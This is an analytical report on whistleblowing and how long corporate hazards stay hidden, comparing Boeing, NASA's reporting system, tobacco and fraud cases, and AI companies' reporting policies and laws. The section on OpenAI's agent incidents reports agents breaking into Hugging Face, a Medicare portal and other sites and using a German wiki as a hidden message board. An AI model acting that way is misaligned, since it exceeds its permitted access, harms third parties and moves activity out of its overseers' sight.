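In December 2015, nearly three years before the first crash, a Boeing engineer asked colleagues by email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. It was the right question, and those colleagues could have changed the design, but they decided it met Boeing's safety requirements. John Hamilton, then chief engineer of Boeing's commercial aircraft division, later told the committee that such emails showed an open culture in which engineers raised questions. He may have been right about the culture, but the engineer's freedom to ask did not help passengers, because nobody independent of the programme checked the answer.

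Curtis Ewbank, an engineer who worked on the MAX's flight deck, said managers had rejected synthetic airspeed, which compares several sources of data and can detect a faulty sensor. Boeing had already put it on the 787. Ewbank alleged that managers refused because of the cost and because pilots might need more training. He filed an internal ethics complaint in 2019, after both crashes, and wrote that he feared retaliation despite the company's assurances. He acknowledged that nobody could be certain the feature would have prevented the accidents. The complaint came too late to test whether Boeing's ethics office would have overruled the managers, but it indicates that engineers had proposed the feature through ordinary channels and managers had turned them down.

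In June 2018, Ed Pierson, a senior manager at Boeing's 737 MAX factory, emailed the head of the 737 programme and recommended stopping production because exhausted staff were making mistakes. Boeing kept the line running. After the first crash, Pierson wrote to the chief executive and then the board, again without success. Whether factory defects contributed to either crash is still disputed, but his warning had reached the top of the company by early 2019, and nobody there was required to pass it to the FAA.

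Mark Forkner, the MAX's chief technical pilot, did not use a reporting channel. In early 2016 he asked the FAA to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed, believing the software would operate only in rare high-speed manoeuvres. That November he discovered in a simulator that it also operated at low speeds. He messaged a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". He had not told the FAA about the low-speed operation when it certified the aircraft four months later.

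Boeing gave the messages to the Justice Department in February 2019, a few weeks before the second crash, but the FAA did not receive them until October. Boeing was under criminal investigation, which explains why its lawyers went to the Justice Department first but hardly justifies making the safety regulator wait another eight months. Boeing later admitted in a settlement that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA. A jury acquitted Forkner of fraud in March 2022, after his lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had never told him about the change to MCAS. If that is right, Boeing was failing to inform its own employees who dealt with the FAA, as well as the FAA itself.

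Boeing reorganised its system after the crashes. Congress required the FAA to set up an expert panel, which reviewed more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, held over 250 interviews and reported in February 2024. The panel found that the reorganisation had reduced managers' opportunities to interfere with authorised representatives, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and layoff rankings. Employees were confused about which reporting system to use, and a manager who decided someone's pay might also investigate that person's safety report.

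A panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX in flight in January 2024. Boeing said that reports to its Speak Up system rose by more than 500% in the first two months of that year, compared with the same period in 2023. Staff may have trusted the system more or seen more defects, or managers may have urged them to use it, so the number of reports alone is weak evidence of whether the system works.

### NASA's reporting system for pilots

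American aviation also has a reporting channel run by neither the employer nor the regulator. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington while descending to land, killing 92 people. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident and reported it to United, which warned its own pilots. The internal channel had worked as United intended, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

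The FAA then set up its own reporting programme, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 it asked NASA, which had technical expertise and no power to punish them, to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send their reports to NASA. Analysts, many of them retired pilots and controllers, read each report and may call the reporter for details. They then remove identifying information and return the part of the form with the reporter's name. They send urgent hazards to the FAA or others who can act, and add many anonymised reports to a public database.

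To encourage reporting, the FAA waives the penalty if it later finds that a pilot broke a rule, provided that the pilot reported the event within ten days, acted inadvertently and had no other violation in the previous five years. The protection excludes accidents and crimes. It binds only the FAA, so an airline can still discipline a pilot if it learns of the event some other way.

NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has collected more than two million since 1976. It says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. Pooling reports makes patterns easier to spot. If a confusing chart causes one near miss a year at each of ten airlines, each airline sees an apparently isolated error, while NASA sees ten similar ones. But the totals can't be used to tell how common a hazard is, because reporting is voluntary and people who want the immunity that comes with it are more likely to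 report.

The 737 MAX also showed the limits of NASA's system. After the second crash, the *Dallas Morning News* found at least five complaints about the aircraft in the public database. One pilot had written in November 2018 that it was "unconscionable" to have crews fly it without adequate training or full information about its systems. Some of the other complaints described the nose dropping while the autopilot was on, which probably had a different cause, since MCAS worked only with the autopilot off. Nobody was required to act on these reports. The pilots also knew much less than Boeing's engineers, who had no comparable system for reporting doubts about a design.

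AI companies would find parts of this system hard to copy. A pilot's report is hard to trace once the name is removed, because the US has hundreds of thousands of pilots and many could have made the same mistake. With a report about an unreleased AI model, readers might be able to narrow the author down to ten people even after an analyst had removed the names, and removing trade secrets could leave the report too vague to be useful. AI engineers also mainly fear retaliation by their employer, which an agency's promise of immunity would not prevent. An independent recipient could still notice when reports from several companies described the same failure. The 2024 Right to Warn letter asked for such a recipient.

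### OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy

OpenAI (2026) updated its Raising Concerns Policy on 12 January. The policy separates AI safety concerns from misconduct such as fraud, harassment or security violations. A safety concern is any good-faith worry that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society. Examples include inadequate safeguards, gaps in testing before a launch, and failure to follow the Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities. Employees can report anonymously and need only a reasonable belief that something requires attention.

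| | Misconduct report | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Where to raise it | A manager, Compliance, HR, Legal, Security or the anonymous Integrity Line | Normal discussions at work, or at any time Compliance or the Integrity Line |
| First reply | OpenAI aims for two business days | No deadline |
| Later reply | An update within 30 days, barring extenuating circumstances | Notice when the review ends, with no deadline |
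| What reviewers try to establish | Whether someone broke a law or policy | Whether the right people decided, or are deciding, with enough information |
| Who else may hear of it | The board's Audit Committee | Senior leaders, the internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee |

The most important difference is what reviewers try to establish. OpenAI does not treat the review of a safety concern as a formal investigation. Compliance, working with subject experts, may conclude that the concern is about a business decision made by the appropriate people, and end the review. Boeing's decision on synthetic airspeed might well have passed this test, because the responsible managers had heard the engineers' case and rejected it.

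OpenAI reasonably argues that researchers often disagree about safety, and that a company could release almost nothing if it investigated every objection. It also argues that people need a lot of context to evaluate these concerns, which favours review by colleagues who know the model. But those colleagues may be working to the same deadline and also want to launch. A reviewer from outside the project could assess whether the decision was sound without giving every critic a veto.

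The two categories also give an employee who wants a quick response a reason to accuse a colleague rather than describe a technical problem. OpenAI counts an intentional violation of its AI safety policies as misconduct, so reporting one brings an investigation and the 30-day update. Reporting an equally dangerous flaw that nobody intended brings neither.

At OpenAI, Compliance decides whether a safety concern goes to the board. In answers published in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), OpenAI said that staff could report to a board member or board committee, but its January 2026 policy does not list the board as a place to take concerns. An employee could still write to a director, as Leopold Aschenbrenner did before OpenAI dismissed him, but the policy does not clearly approve this.

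OpenAI's policy is much stronger on reports to government. Staff are "always free to report concerns to an outside authority", including Congress, regulators and the California attorney general, and need not tell OpenAI first. OpenAI promises not to retaliate against anyone who reports in good faith. Boeing's authorised representatives had a duty to the FAA and still kept quiet, so permission alone may not produce many reports, but it removes one excuse for punishing staff who make them.

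OpenAI gives no similar general promise to staff who speak to the press. It lists as misconduct both media leaks and the use of unapproved communication channels, which became an issue in the October 2026 dismissals. According to the policy's appendix for the European Union, the law there may protect public disclosure in limited circumstances, such as when earlier reports brought no timely action or the danger is imminent. The policy has no such exception for an engineer in San Francisco.

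In 2025 the Future of Life Institute asked companies whether they protected disclosures to outsiders such as regulators, journalists and civil-society groups when internal channels had failed. OpenAI chose the strongest answer available, full protection, but its note mentioned only government agencies. Readers comparing companies by these answers should therefore check the policies themselves where they can.

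### AIWI's assessment

AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, reviewed OpenAI's 2024 policy and sent the company 13 recommendations. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that the revised policy at least partly met eight of them, including three of the five AIWI considered critical. The policy grew from three pages to 13. OpenAI told AIWI it had already been working on the revision, so the review may not have caused the changes.

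The count combines full and partial improvements, and AIWI called it preliminary. AIWI also seems to have given too much credit for deadlines. It praised the promises to acknowledge reports within two business days and provide an update within 30 days without noting that they apply only to misconduct, so they do little for an engineer worried about a model's behaviour.

AIWI also found no explanation of how independent Compliance is from executives, no way to appeal and no regular publication of results. It doubted that the promise against retaliation gave staff any rights they could enforce in court beyond those they already had by law. Outside the European appendix, OpenAI does not explicitly commit to getting consent from the person who made a report before sharing information that could identify them. Some of these protections may exist in practice, but an employee deciding whether to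 report can't rely on them if they aren't written down.

AIWI campaigns for whistleblowers and is likely to judge companies strictly, but it called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive that any frontier AI company had published. Companies that published no policy avoided such detailed criticism, so OpenAI's longer list of known faults is not evidence that its system is worse.

### What the other companies have published

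Anthropic published a whistleblowing policy in December 2025 that covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who at the time was co-founder Jared Kaplan. Reports about that officer go to Anthropic's president. This keeps the officer from investigating himself, but he and the president both have a large stake in the company's success.

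Anthropic also committed to monitoring how well its policy works through internal and external reviews, which AIWI called a first for a frontier AI company. Publishing the results would be even more useful, because outsiders could see how many people had reported concerns and what happened to them. Anthropic (2026) posted a revised policy in March that added reporting channels and a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a breach. That should help people who are unsure and don't want to accuse anyone.

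AIWI reported that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their full whistleblowing policies by late January 2026. Outsiders could see only general codes of conduct and what the companies chose to tell the Future of Life Institute.

| Company | What outsiders can read | What else is known |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A general policy, with separate treatment of AI safety | Staff may report to authorities without telling the company |
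| Anthropic | A policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy | It handles other misconduct under unpublished policies |
| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct | It told the institute that it resolves reports within 90 days |
| Meta | A code of conduct and a link to its hotline | The code mentions a whistleblower policy that outsiders can't retrieve |
| xAI | A brief statement that staff may report imminent threats to public safety to government agencies | It told the institute that its policy covers violations of law |

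The details about Meta and xAI's public statement come from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). xAI's narrow scope is a serious weakness, because a model can be dangerous even when no one has broken a law. In the same survey, Anthropic and Google DeepMind said their policies also covered safety concerns where no rule had been broken, pressure to suppress such concerns, and misleading statements to regulators or the public.

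On paper, Google DeepMind's answers were among the best. It told the institute that staff could go to regulators or other outside parties if the company missed its deadlines. But it acknowledged that some contract clauses limited public disclosure, and it did not mention the lifetime ban on criticism. The policies are private, so outsiders cannot check the rest of Google's answers against their wording.

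AI companies seem to have no good reason to keep their reporting policies secret, since the committee names, deadlines and legal promises in them would not help a competitor train a model. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers lists publishing the policy on a company's website as an example of a healthy risk culture, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025). AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, said in Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* that an unnamed AI company had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign to get such policies published. California now requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel, as LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains, so some of these companies need one even if they don't publish its rules.

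### Ryan Beiermeister's dismissal

OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, the vice-president who led its product policy team, in early January 2026, around the time it issued the new policy. Newser's *OpenAI Fires VP Who Wasn't on Board With 'Adult Mode'* (2026), which summarises *Wall Street Journal* reporting, says the company accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false". The newspaper's sources said she had opposed a planned ChatGPT feature that would let adults generate erotic content. She reportedly doubted that OpenAI could reliably block material exploiting children or keep minors away from the feature.

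OpenAI praised her work and said her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised. Its policy prohibits retaliation but doesn't, and couldn't reasonably, shield people from discipline for other reasons. The public evidence doesn't establish which account is right. Other staff and some members of OpenAI's advisory council on well-being had also objected to the feature. If OpenAI took no action against them, that would slightly weaken the case for retaliation, although a vice-president might have been a bigger obstacle.

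The dates of the discrimination complaint and of her objections would help most. The complaint would be hard to explain as retaliation if it came before the objections, and would deserve more suspicion if it surfaced soon after them. OpenAI has good reason to protect the colleague's privacy, but it could disclose the dates, and whether someone independent had investigated, without naming anyone. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that its whistleblowing function could investigate senior managers and hire outside experts without approval. If the function used those powers in a disputed dismissal, the remaining staff would have some reason to trust it.

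### Whether staff trust the channels

Most people who report concerns outside their company try their employer first. AIWI cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) showing that about 75% of successful whistleblowers in 2021 had first reported internally. It also reports that 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC documented involved people who had done so. The two groups are not quite comparable, but if they were, these figures would imply that reporting internally first makes someone about six times as likely to suffer retaliation. Part of the reason is that a person who goes straight to the SEC can remain anonymous, so the employer doesn't know whom to punish.

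These figures make internal channels look worse than they are, because people whose employers fix the problem have no reason to go to the SEC. The same bias affects AIWI's review of six named whistleblowers, including Timnit Gebru, all of whom had tried internal channels before going outside. AIWI's *AI Companies* cites a broader study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies, which found that companies with more reports faced fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. The reports may not have caused the difference, since better-run companies may both encourage reports and break fewer laws, but the result gives executives little reason to fear a large number of internal reports.

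There is less evidence from AI companies. One insider told AIWI that even asking about the reporting procedures felt uncomfortable, and another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation". These worries are believable, and the Boeing panel's findings about pay and layoff rankings show how such consequences could arise. But a few anonymous comments can't show how common these worries are among AI staff.

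In October 2026, *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that 82% of AI workers had stayed silent about safety concerns, based on a survey by Movchan Agency. The survey question was broader than the headline suggests, since it covered keeping quiet in an internal meeting about a "safety, capability, or accuracy" concern because speaking felt professionally risky. The figure would therefore include someone who once let a colleague exaggerate a product's accuracy as well as someone who hid evidence of a dangerous model.

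The survey also covered "AI workers", which could include people who build customer-service tools as well as those who train frontier models. Its value depends on how Movchan found these people and confirmed their jobs, and on how many answered. Self-selection alone could produce a large error. If only half of AI workers had ever kept quiet in this way, but that half were four and a half times as likely as the rest to take the survey, the result would still be 82%.

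Mousicos also reports that 42% cited fear of an industry blacklist as a reason for staying silent, and 40% cited fear of losing equity. Those answers fit what former OpenAI staff had said about their exit agreements, but they are more useful as a list of worries to investigate than as measurements. The 82% figure does not show that four in five employees at frontier AI companies have concealed a safety hazard. Boeing's older survey is more informative about its own staff because the respondents were a known group asked about a specific kind of pressure.

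AIWI has designed a survey with Coventry University that should avoid some of these problems. It is open only to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and includes questions that only someone working there should be able to answer. It has separate questions about awareness of concerns, barriers to speaking up and the channels people use. Staff with bad experiences may still be more likely to respond, and complete anonymity makes it harder to confirm who respondents are. A company could make the sample more representative by giving all its staff time to take an independent survey and agreeing in advance to publish the results.

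## How long concealed hazards took to become public

Dated records from several of the companies discussed so far make it possible to measure the disclosure lag, the time between a company documenting a hazard and the public learning what the company knew. Surveys can suggest how many employees keep quiet, but not how long the public waits as a result.

Each lag below runs from the date of an internal record of the company's own finding, message or contract term to the date that item first appeared in a journal, newspaper, court filing or official hearing.

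| What the company knew | Documented inside | Public | Lag | What held it back | Route out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exxon's climate modelling | 1982 | 1984 | About 2 years | Publication review, which cleared it | Scientific papers |
| Boeing pilot's messages about MCAS | November 2016 | October 2019 | 2 years 11 months | Staff kept it internal; later, a criminal investigation | Official investigations |
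| OpenAI's threat to leavers' equity | 2019 | May 2024 | About 5 years | Secrecy term in the exit agreement | Former staff and a reporter |
| Meta's study of people who left Facebook | 2020 | November 2025 | About 5 years | Decision not to publish | Discovery |
| Levothyroxine brands work equally well | End of 1990 | April 1996 | 5 years 4 months | Sponsor's veto | Newspaper report |
| Philip Morris's nicotine experiments on rats | Autumn 1982 | March 1994 | About 11½ years | Publication review, confidentiality agreement | FDA inquiry and a hearing in Congress |
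| Brown & Williamson lawyer's memo calling nicotine addictive | 1963 | 1994 | About 31 years | Confidentiality of legal files | Leak |
| Letter telling Exxon's headquarters the modelling results | 1982 | 2015 | About 33 years | Confidentiality of internal documents | Journalists |

Exxon has two rows because it published its science but not its correspondence. Its modellers published their work on evaporation in a scientific volume in 1984. Roger Cohen's 1982 letter about the same work became public in September 2015, when Inside Climate News published a collection of company documents. Climate scientists could therefore read the result after two years, but the public did not learn for 33 years that headquarters had received it. Counting from James Black's 1977 briefing would make the longer lag 38 years, though Black was mostly describing other people's research.

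Different end dates would change some of the other figures. Victor DeNoble and Paul Mele described their nicotine work at scientific meetings in 1986, so some specialists heard about it eight years before the public did. The levothyroxine lag is a year longer if it ends with the *JAMA* paper, which gave doctors the full data.

A longer lag isn't necessarily more harmful. Boeing's lag was less than three years, but both 737 MAX crashes happened during it. The levothyroxine delay lasted almost twice as long and mainly cost people money. OpenAI's exit terms restricted people who might have known of a safety hazard, though the terms were not themselves a hazard.

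### How the tobacco documents came out

Merrell Williams, the paralegal who leaked Brown & Williamson's files, worked for a Louisville law firm that was sorting them to prepare for lawsuits. He copied about 4,000 pages despite having signed a confidentiality agreement. In 1993 he demanded compensation from the company for heart disease, and the company got a court order to stop him from discussing what he had read. Readers could judge the documents without trusting Williams, who would have been an easy witness to discredit, and the company's attempts to recover the documents suggested they were real.

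By May 1994 copies of Brown & Williamson's papers had reached newspapers, Congress and Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, who received a box from a sender calling himself "Mr. Butts". The company sued the university to get the papers back. A California judge refused in May 1995, partly because so much of the material was already public, and the university was then free to put the papers online.

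Williams could take only the papers he handled. Minnesota and the insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota sued the tobacco companies in August 1994 and used discovery to obtain more than 30 million pages, over 7,000 times as many as he took. The companies tried to withhold some documents as private communications with their lawyers. In 1998 the court ordered them to hand over about 39,000 of these, under an exception for legal advice that furthers a crime or fraud. The US Supreme Court declined to intervene.

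Discovery normally gives documents only to the other side's lawyers. A judge may seal them, and a settlement can keep them sealed permanently. Minnesota's May 1998 settlement with the tobacco companies instead opened their document collections to the public. That November, the companies settled with 46 other states and agreed to post documents on public websites. In 2002, the University of California, San Francisco opened a searchable archive that now holds millions of documents.

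The tobacco lawsuits produced far more evidence than any employee could have, and no employee had to volunteer it. But Minnesota's case took almost four years, and the state had grounds to sue only because smoking had already made many people ill. Lawsuits are much less useful for exposing a hazard that hasn't hurt anyone yet. A company can also prepare for lawsuits by having lawyers screen sensitive studies, as former employees allege Meta did. It may later argue that its discussions of those studies are privileged.

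### How OpenAI's agent incidents became known

OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face's systems over the weekend of 11–12 July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) made the breach public on 16 July, before the company knew whose agents were responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said the agents were its own, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Tom's Hardware reported that OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face.

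Hugging Face also published the fuller early account. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face released a 23-page report at the end of July, with contributions from OpenAI, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its own blog post and promised more "in the coming weeks". OpenAI also disclosed that the agent had accessed four other services in the same incident, according to Abdullahi (2026) in *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*.

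Two earlier incidents came to light afterwards.

| Incident | When it happened | When OpenAI knew | First public account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | 11–12 July | By 21 July | Hugging Face, 16 July |
| Takeover of a German wiki | From May | Some weeks before 4 September | Outside researchers and Reuters, 4 September |
| Breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August | Australian government, 24 September |

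Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd discovered the German incident in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised agent activity. They found more than 15,000 edits by agents using the wiki as a message board. According to Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026), OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks but kept quiet while executives dealt with the Hugging Face break-in. People familiar with the matter also said that some staff, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation.

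OpenAI called the claim about its legal team false. It said the German activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and would not have belonged in a report on that incident. This explains why one report left it out, but not why OpenAI had published nothing about it elsewhere.

The Australian case is the best documented, because the government released almost 100 pages of messages. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) used them to reconstruct the dates. The agent entered the portal on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September it emailed an inbox for public tips at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. The agency's staff saw the message the next day, but the prime minister's office did not hear of the breach until nine days after the email. *OpenAI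 Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported the government's announcement on 24 September.

The public waited 97 days to learn that an OpenAI agent had got into a Medicare portal. OpenAI took 54 days to find and document the breach and another 29 to notify the agency, and the government took the last 14. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reported that OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation and give agencies a detailed account, but conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

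An immediate public announcement could have led attackers to a hole that was still open, which was a reason to wait. The same risk was a reason to tell the agency quickly, so that it could close the hole while OpenAI kept investigating.

OpenAI was first to disclose another set of incidents, announcing on 25 September that its agents had used two SEC websites and data from the Census Bureau in unexpected ways. It said the agents had seen only public information. The same day, Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reported that Transluce had also given OpenAI new details about agent activity the company already knew of. Sam Altman admitted that OpenAI had "not been as fast as we would have liked"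 in disclosing incidents, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI systems go rogue and meddle with US state sites* (2026).

These lags are far shorter than those at the tobacco companies, partly because the agents had acted on other people's computers. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse, and anyone could read the German wiki. A worrying result from a test inside OpenAI's own systems would have left outsiders no such evidence. Even in the German case, researchers could work out what the agents had done, but Reuters had to rely on people familiar with the matter to find out how long OpenAI had known.

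### Who exposes corporate fraud

Researchers have counted these routes more systematically for financial fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They drew the cases from shareholder lawsuits against companies with at least $750 million in assets, excluding suits that courts had dismissed, those that had settled for less than $3 million and several other groups. The companies settled before a verdict, so no court established that they had intended to deceive anyone.

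For each case, the researchers read about 800 news articles to identify who had first exposed the problem. For example, they credited the Enron case to the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than to Sherron Watkins, the employee usually called its whistleblower. In 34% of cases, the company itself had first exposed the problem.

Employees exposed 17% of the other 152 cases, more than any other group, according to the article's 2009 manuscript. Short sellers, investors who profit when a share price falls, accounted for 14.5%. Journalists and industry regulators accounted for 13% each, auditors for about 10% and the SEC for 7%. When the researchers gave more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements, the journalists' share rose to 24%. Employees may have secretly tipped off some of those journalists, so the employees' share may be too low.

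Dyck and colleagues looked more closely at 27 cases that employees had exposed. In 37% of them, the employee stayed anonymous. Of the named employees, 82% (about 14 of 17) said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly. With so few people, the exact percentage is uncertain. In some cases the dismissal may have come first and prompted the disclosure. But people who expected the worst retaliation probably never spoke, so retaliation may typically be more severe than these cases suggest.

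Money seems to have encouraged disclosure. People who report fraud against the US government can receive 15% to 30% of what it recovers, a reward most often available in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of frauds in healthcare and 14% in other industries. The researchers found no sign that the job protections Congress introduced in 2002 made employees more likely to come forward, but their data covered only about two years under the new law.

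### How much fraud goes undetected

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, later tried to estimate how many frauds the earlier study could not have seen. They used the relationship

Pr(fraud) = Pr(fraud and caught) ÷ Pr(caught, given fraud).

The share of frauds that get caught is normally unknown, because nobody can count the undetected ones. Court and company records show only the share of companies that commit fraud and get caught. The collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen after the Enron scandal provided a way to estimate the share of frauds that get caught. Andersen had audited about a fifth of large listed companies. From late 2001 those companies had to find new auditors, while journalists and short sellers searched them for similar frauds.

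Suppose fraud was equally common among Andersen's clients and other companies. If an intense search then exposed old frauds at 9% of Andersen's former clients, while ordinary scrutiny exposed them at 3% of other companies (invented figures), ordinary scrutiny missed at least two-thirds of the frauds. It could have missed more, because the intense search may not have found them all.

The researchers' best estimate was that 33% of corporate frauds are caught, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. Estimates using their four measures of misconduct ranged from 29% to 52%. They concluded that about 10% of large listed American companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

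The method works only if Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies, and earlier comparisons of their accounts support that. Investigators suspicious of Andersen's clients may also have treated more of their borderline mistakes as fraud. In that case, stricter standards would explain part of the gap between the two groups, and the true detection rate would be higher than estimated.

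The Hugging Face break-in also led OpenAI to review its earlier training and evaluation runs. The German and Australian incidents had both begun before the break-in, but OpenAI found the Australian one only through this review and might otherwise never have known about it. Outsiders cannot calculate a detection rate from this case because they have no comparable search of every developer's past runs. But it suggests that a lack of reported incidents is weak evidence that none occurred unless someone has searched for them thoroughly.

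### Cases that never surfaced

A hazard that is still secret can't appear in a table of disclosure lags, so recent companies may look more open than they are. OpenAI is only 11 years old, so nobody could have observed a 30-year lag there. Suppose a company documented ten hazards in 2020, five of which will become public after three years and five after 30. An observer in 2026 would see only the first five, with an average lag of three years, although the average for all ten is 16.5.

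Hazards that companies fixed or announced promptly are also missing, because they rarely become famous examples of concealment. The eight lags therefore don't indicate how long a typical hazard stays secret or how often companies conceal one.

A speech policy is also rarely the only cause of delay. The levothyroxine veto directly accounts for only the last 15 months of a delay of more than five years. At Boeing, nobody has identified a rule that stopped Mark Forkner, whose job included dealing with the FAA, from telling the agency about MCAS. OpenAI did not discover the Medicare breach for 54 days, and could not have reported it during that time under any speech policy.

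To isolate a policy's effect, researchers would need to compare similar hazards at companies with and without the policy. Sockin and colleagues did something like this for harassment. For technical hazards, researchers would first need a list that included the ones companies had kept secret.

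## Laws that void silence clauses and protect people who report

Lawmakers have three main tools for getting warnings out sooner: voiding contract terms that stop people from reporting, forbidding employers to retaliate, and paying for information. Each law covers only certain people reporting on certain subjects to certain recipients, and it usually doesn't help an employee whose case falls outside any one of those limits.

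### Voiding the clause

In 2011, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 21F-17, which bars anyone from impeding a person's reports to the agency about possible securities violations, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC can fine a company for using a contract term that impedes reporting, without showing that the term silenced anyone.

The SEC first penalized a company for impeding whistleblowers in 2015, when the engineering company KBR paid $130,000. KBR had warned witnesses in internal investigations that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter without its lawyers' approval. In 2023 the hedge fund D. E. Shaw paid $10 million, partly because it required about 400 departing employees to declare, before collecting deferred pay, that they had filed no complaint with any government agency. The same year Monolith Resources,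 a privately owned energy company, paid $225,000 because its exit agreements let staff contact the SEC but made them give up any reward for doing so.

OpenAI faced similar allegations. In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about the company's agreements. The whistleblowers said the agreements required staff to get OpenAI's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to waive any reward. Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to Sam Altman that year about the alleged use of "illegally restrictive NDAs", according to his office's *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The SEC complaint has no known public outcome. OpenAI is also privately owned, but the Monolith case shows that this would not exempt it from the rule.

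Rule 21F-17 protects only reports of possible securities law violations. An OpenAI engineer could rely on it to tell the SEC that the company had misled investors about a safety test, but not to report only that the model had failed the test.

California's Silenced No More Act, in force since 2022, lets employees tell anyone, including journalists, about conduct at work that they reasonably believe is unlawful. An exit agreement that restricts speech must state this right and give the employee at least five business days to consult a lawyer. The seven-day deadlines that OpenAI set for some departing employees would normally have met that requirement. But employers can still protect trade secrets and other confidential information that does not involve unlawful acts, which includes most test results.

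British law covers more subjects. It voids a clause to the extent that the clause stops a worker from making a protected disclosure, which can concern a danger to anyone's health or safety even if the employer has broken no law. Google DeepMind's lifetime ban on criticism therefore can't lawfully stop a researcher in London from reporting a dangerous model to the right recipient. The ban may still restrict general criticism, because the courts require a disclosure to contain specific facts. A researcher who calls Google reckless without giving specific facts would probably have no protection.

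On 24 November 2026 the British government announced further limits on NDAs, to start in January. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister calls time on abusers hiding in plain sight* (2026), victims of crime will be free to speak to anyone, including the media, even if they have signed an agreement. The relevant confidentiality clauses in new agreements between workers and employers will also be void if the worker experiences or sees harassment. Neither change covers disclosures about dangerous products.

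Sarah Wynn-Williams, whom Meta's arbitration order still prevents from discussing her book, welcomed the plan but asked for it to go further. "Make it retrospective, ban NDAs, allow people to speak," she said, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams Urges Burnham to Make UK NDA Ban Retrospective* (2026). Her argument for covering existing contracts is strong for AI companies, because the DeepMind staff who worry about the lifetime clause have already signed it. A ban on all NDAs would go too far, because it would also free staff to publish model weights.

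In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) explain another weakness of this approach. Voiding a clause helps people who know their rights and are willing to risk a dispute, but a larger group stays silent because they believe the contract binds them. Rule 21F-17 addresses this by punishing the company for the wording itself.

### Forbidding retaliation

AIR21, an American aviation law passed in 2000, has become a model for other industries. An employee who suffers retaliation for reporting has 90 days to complain to the Labor Department, and must show that the report contributed to the employer's decision. The employer then loses unless it proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. This greatly helps employees, since the employer holds most of the evidence about its own motives.

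However, the procedure can take years. John Barnett, a former quality manager at Boeing, filed an AIR21 complaint in January 2017, and the case was still unresolved when he died in March 2024. AIR21 gives complainants no right to move a stalled case to federal court.

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 gives employees more protection. Once someone shows that they reported and then suffered harm, the employer must prove that it had other grounds for its actions. Since 2 August 2026 the directive has expressly covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a hazard that breaks no law in California may still breach the act. Each member state applies the directive through its own law, so it does little for staff in San Francisco even when it helps their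 colleagues in Paris or Dublin.

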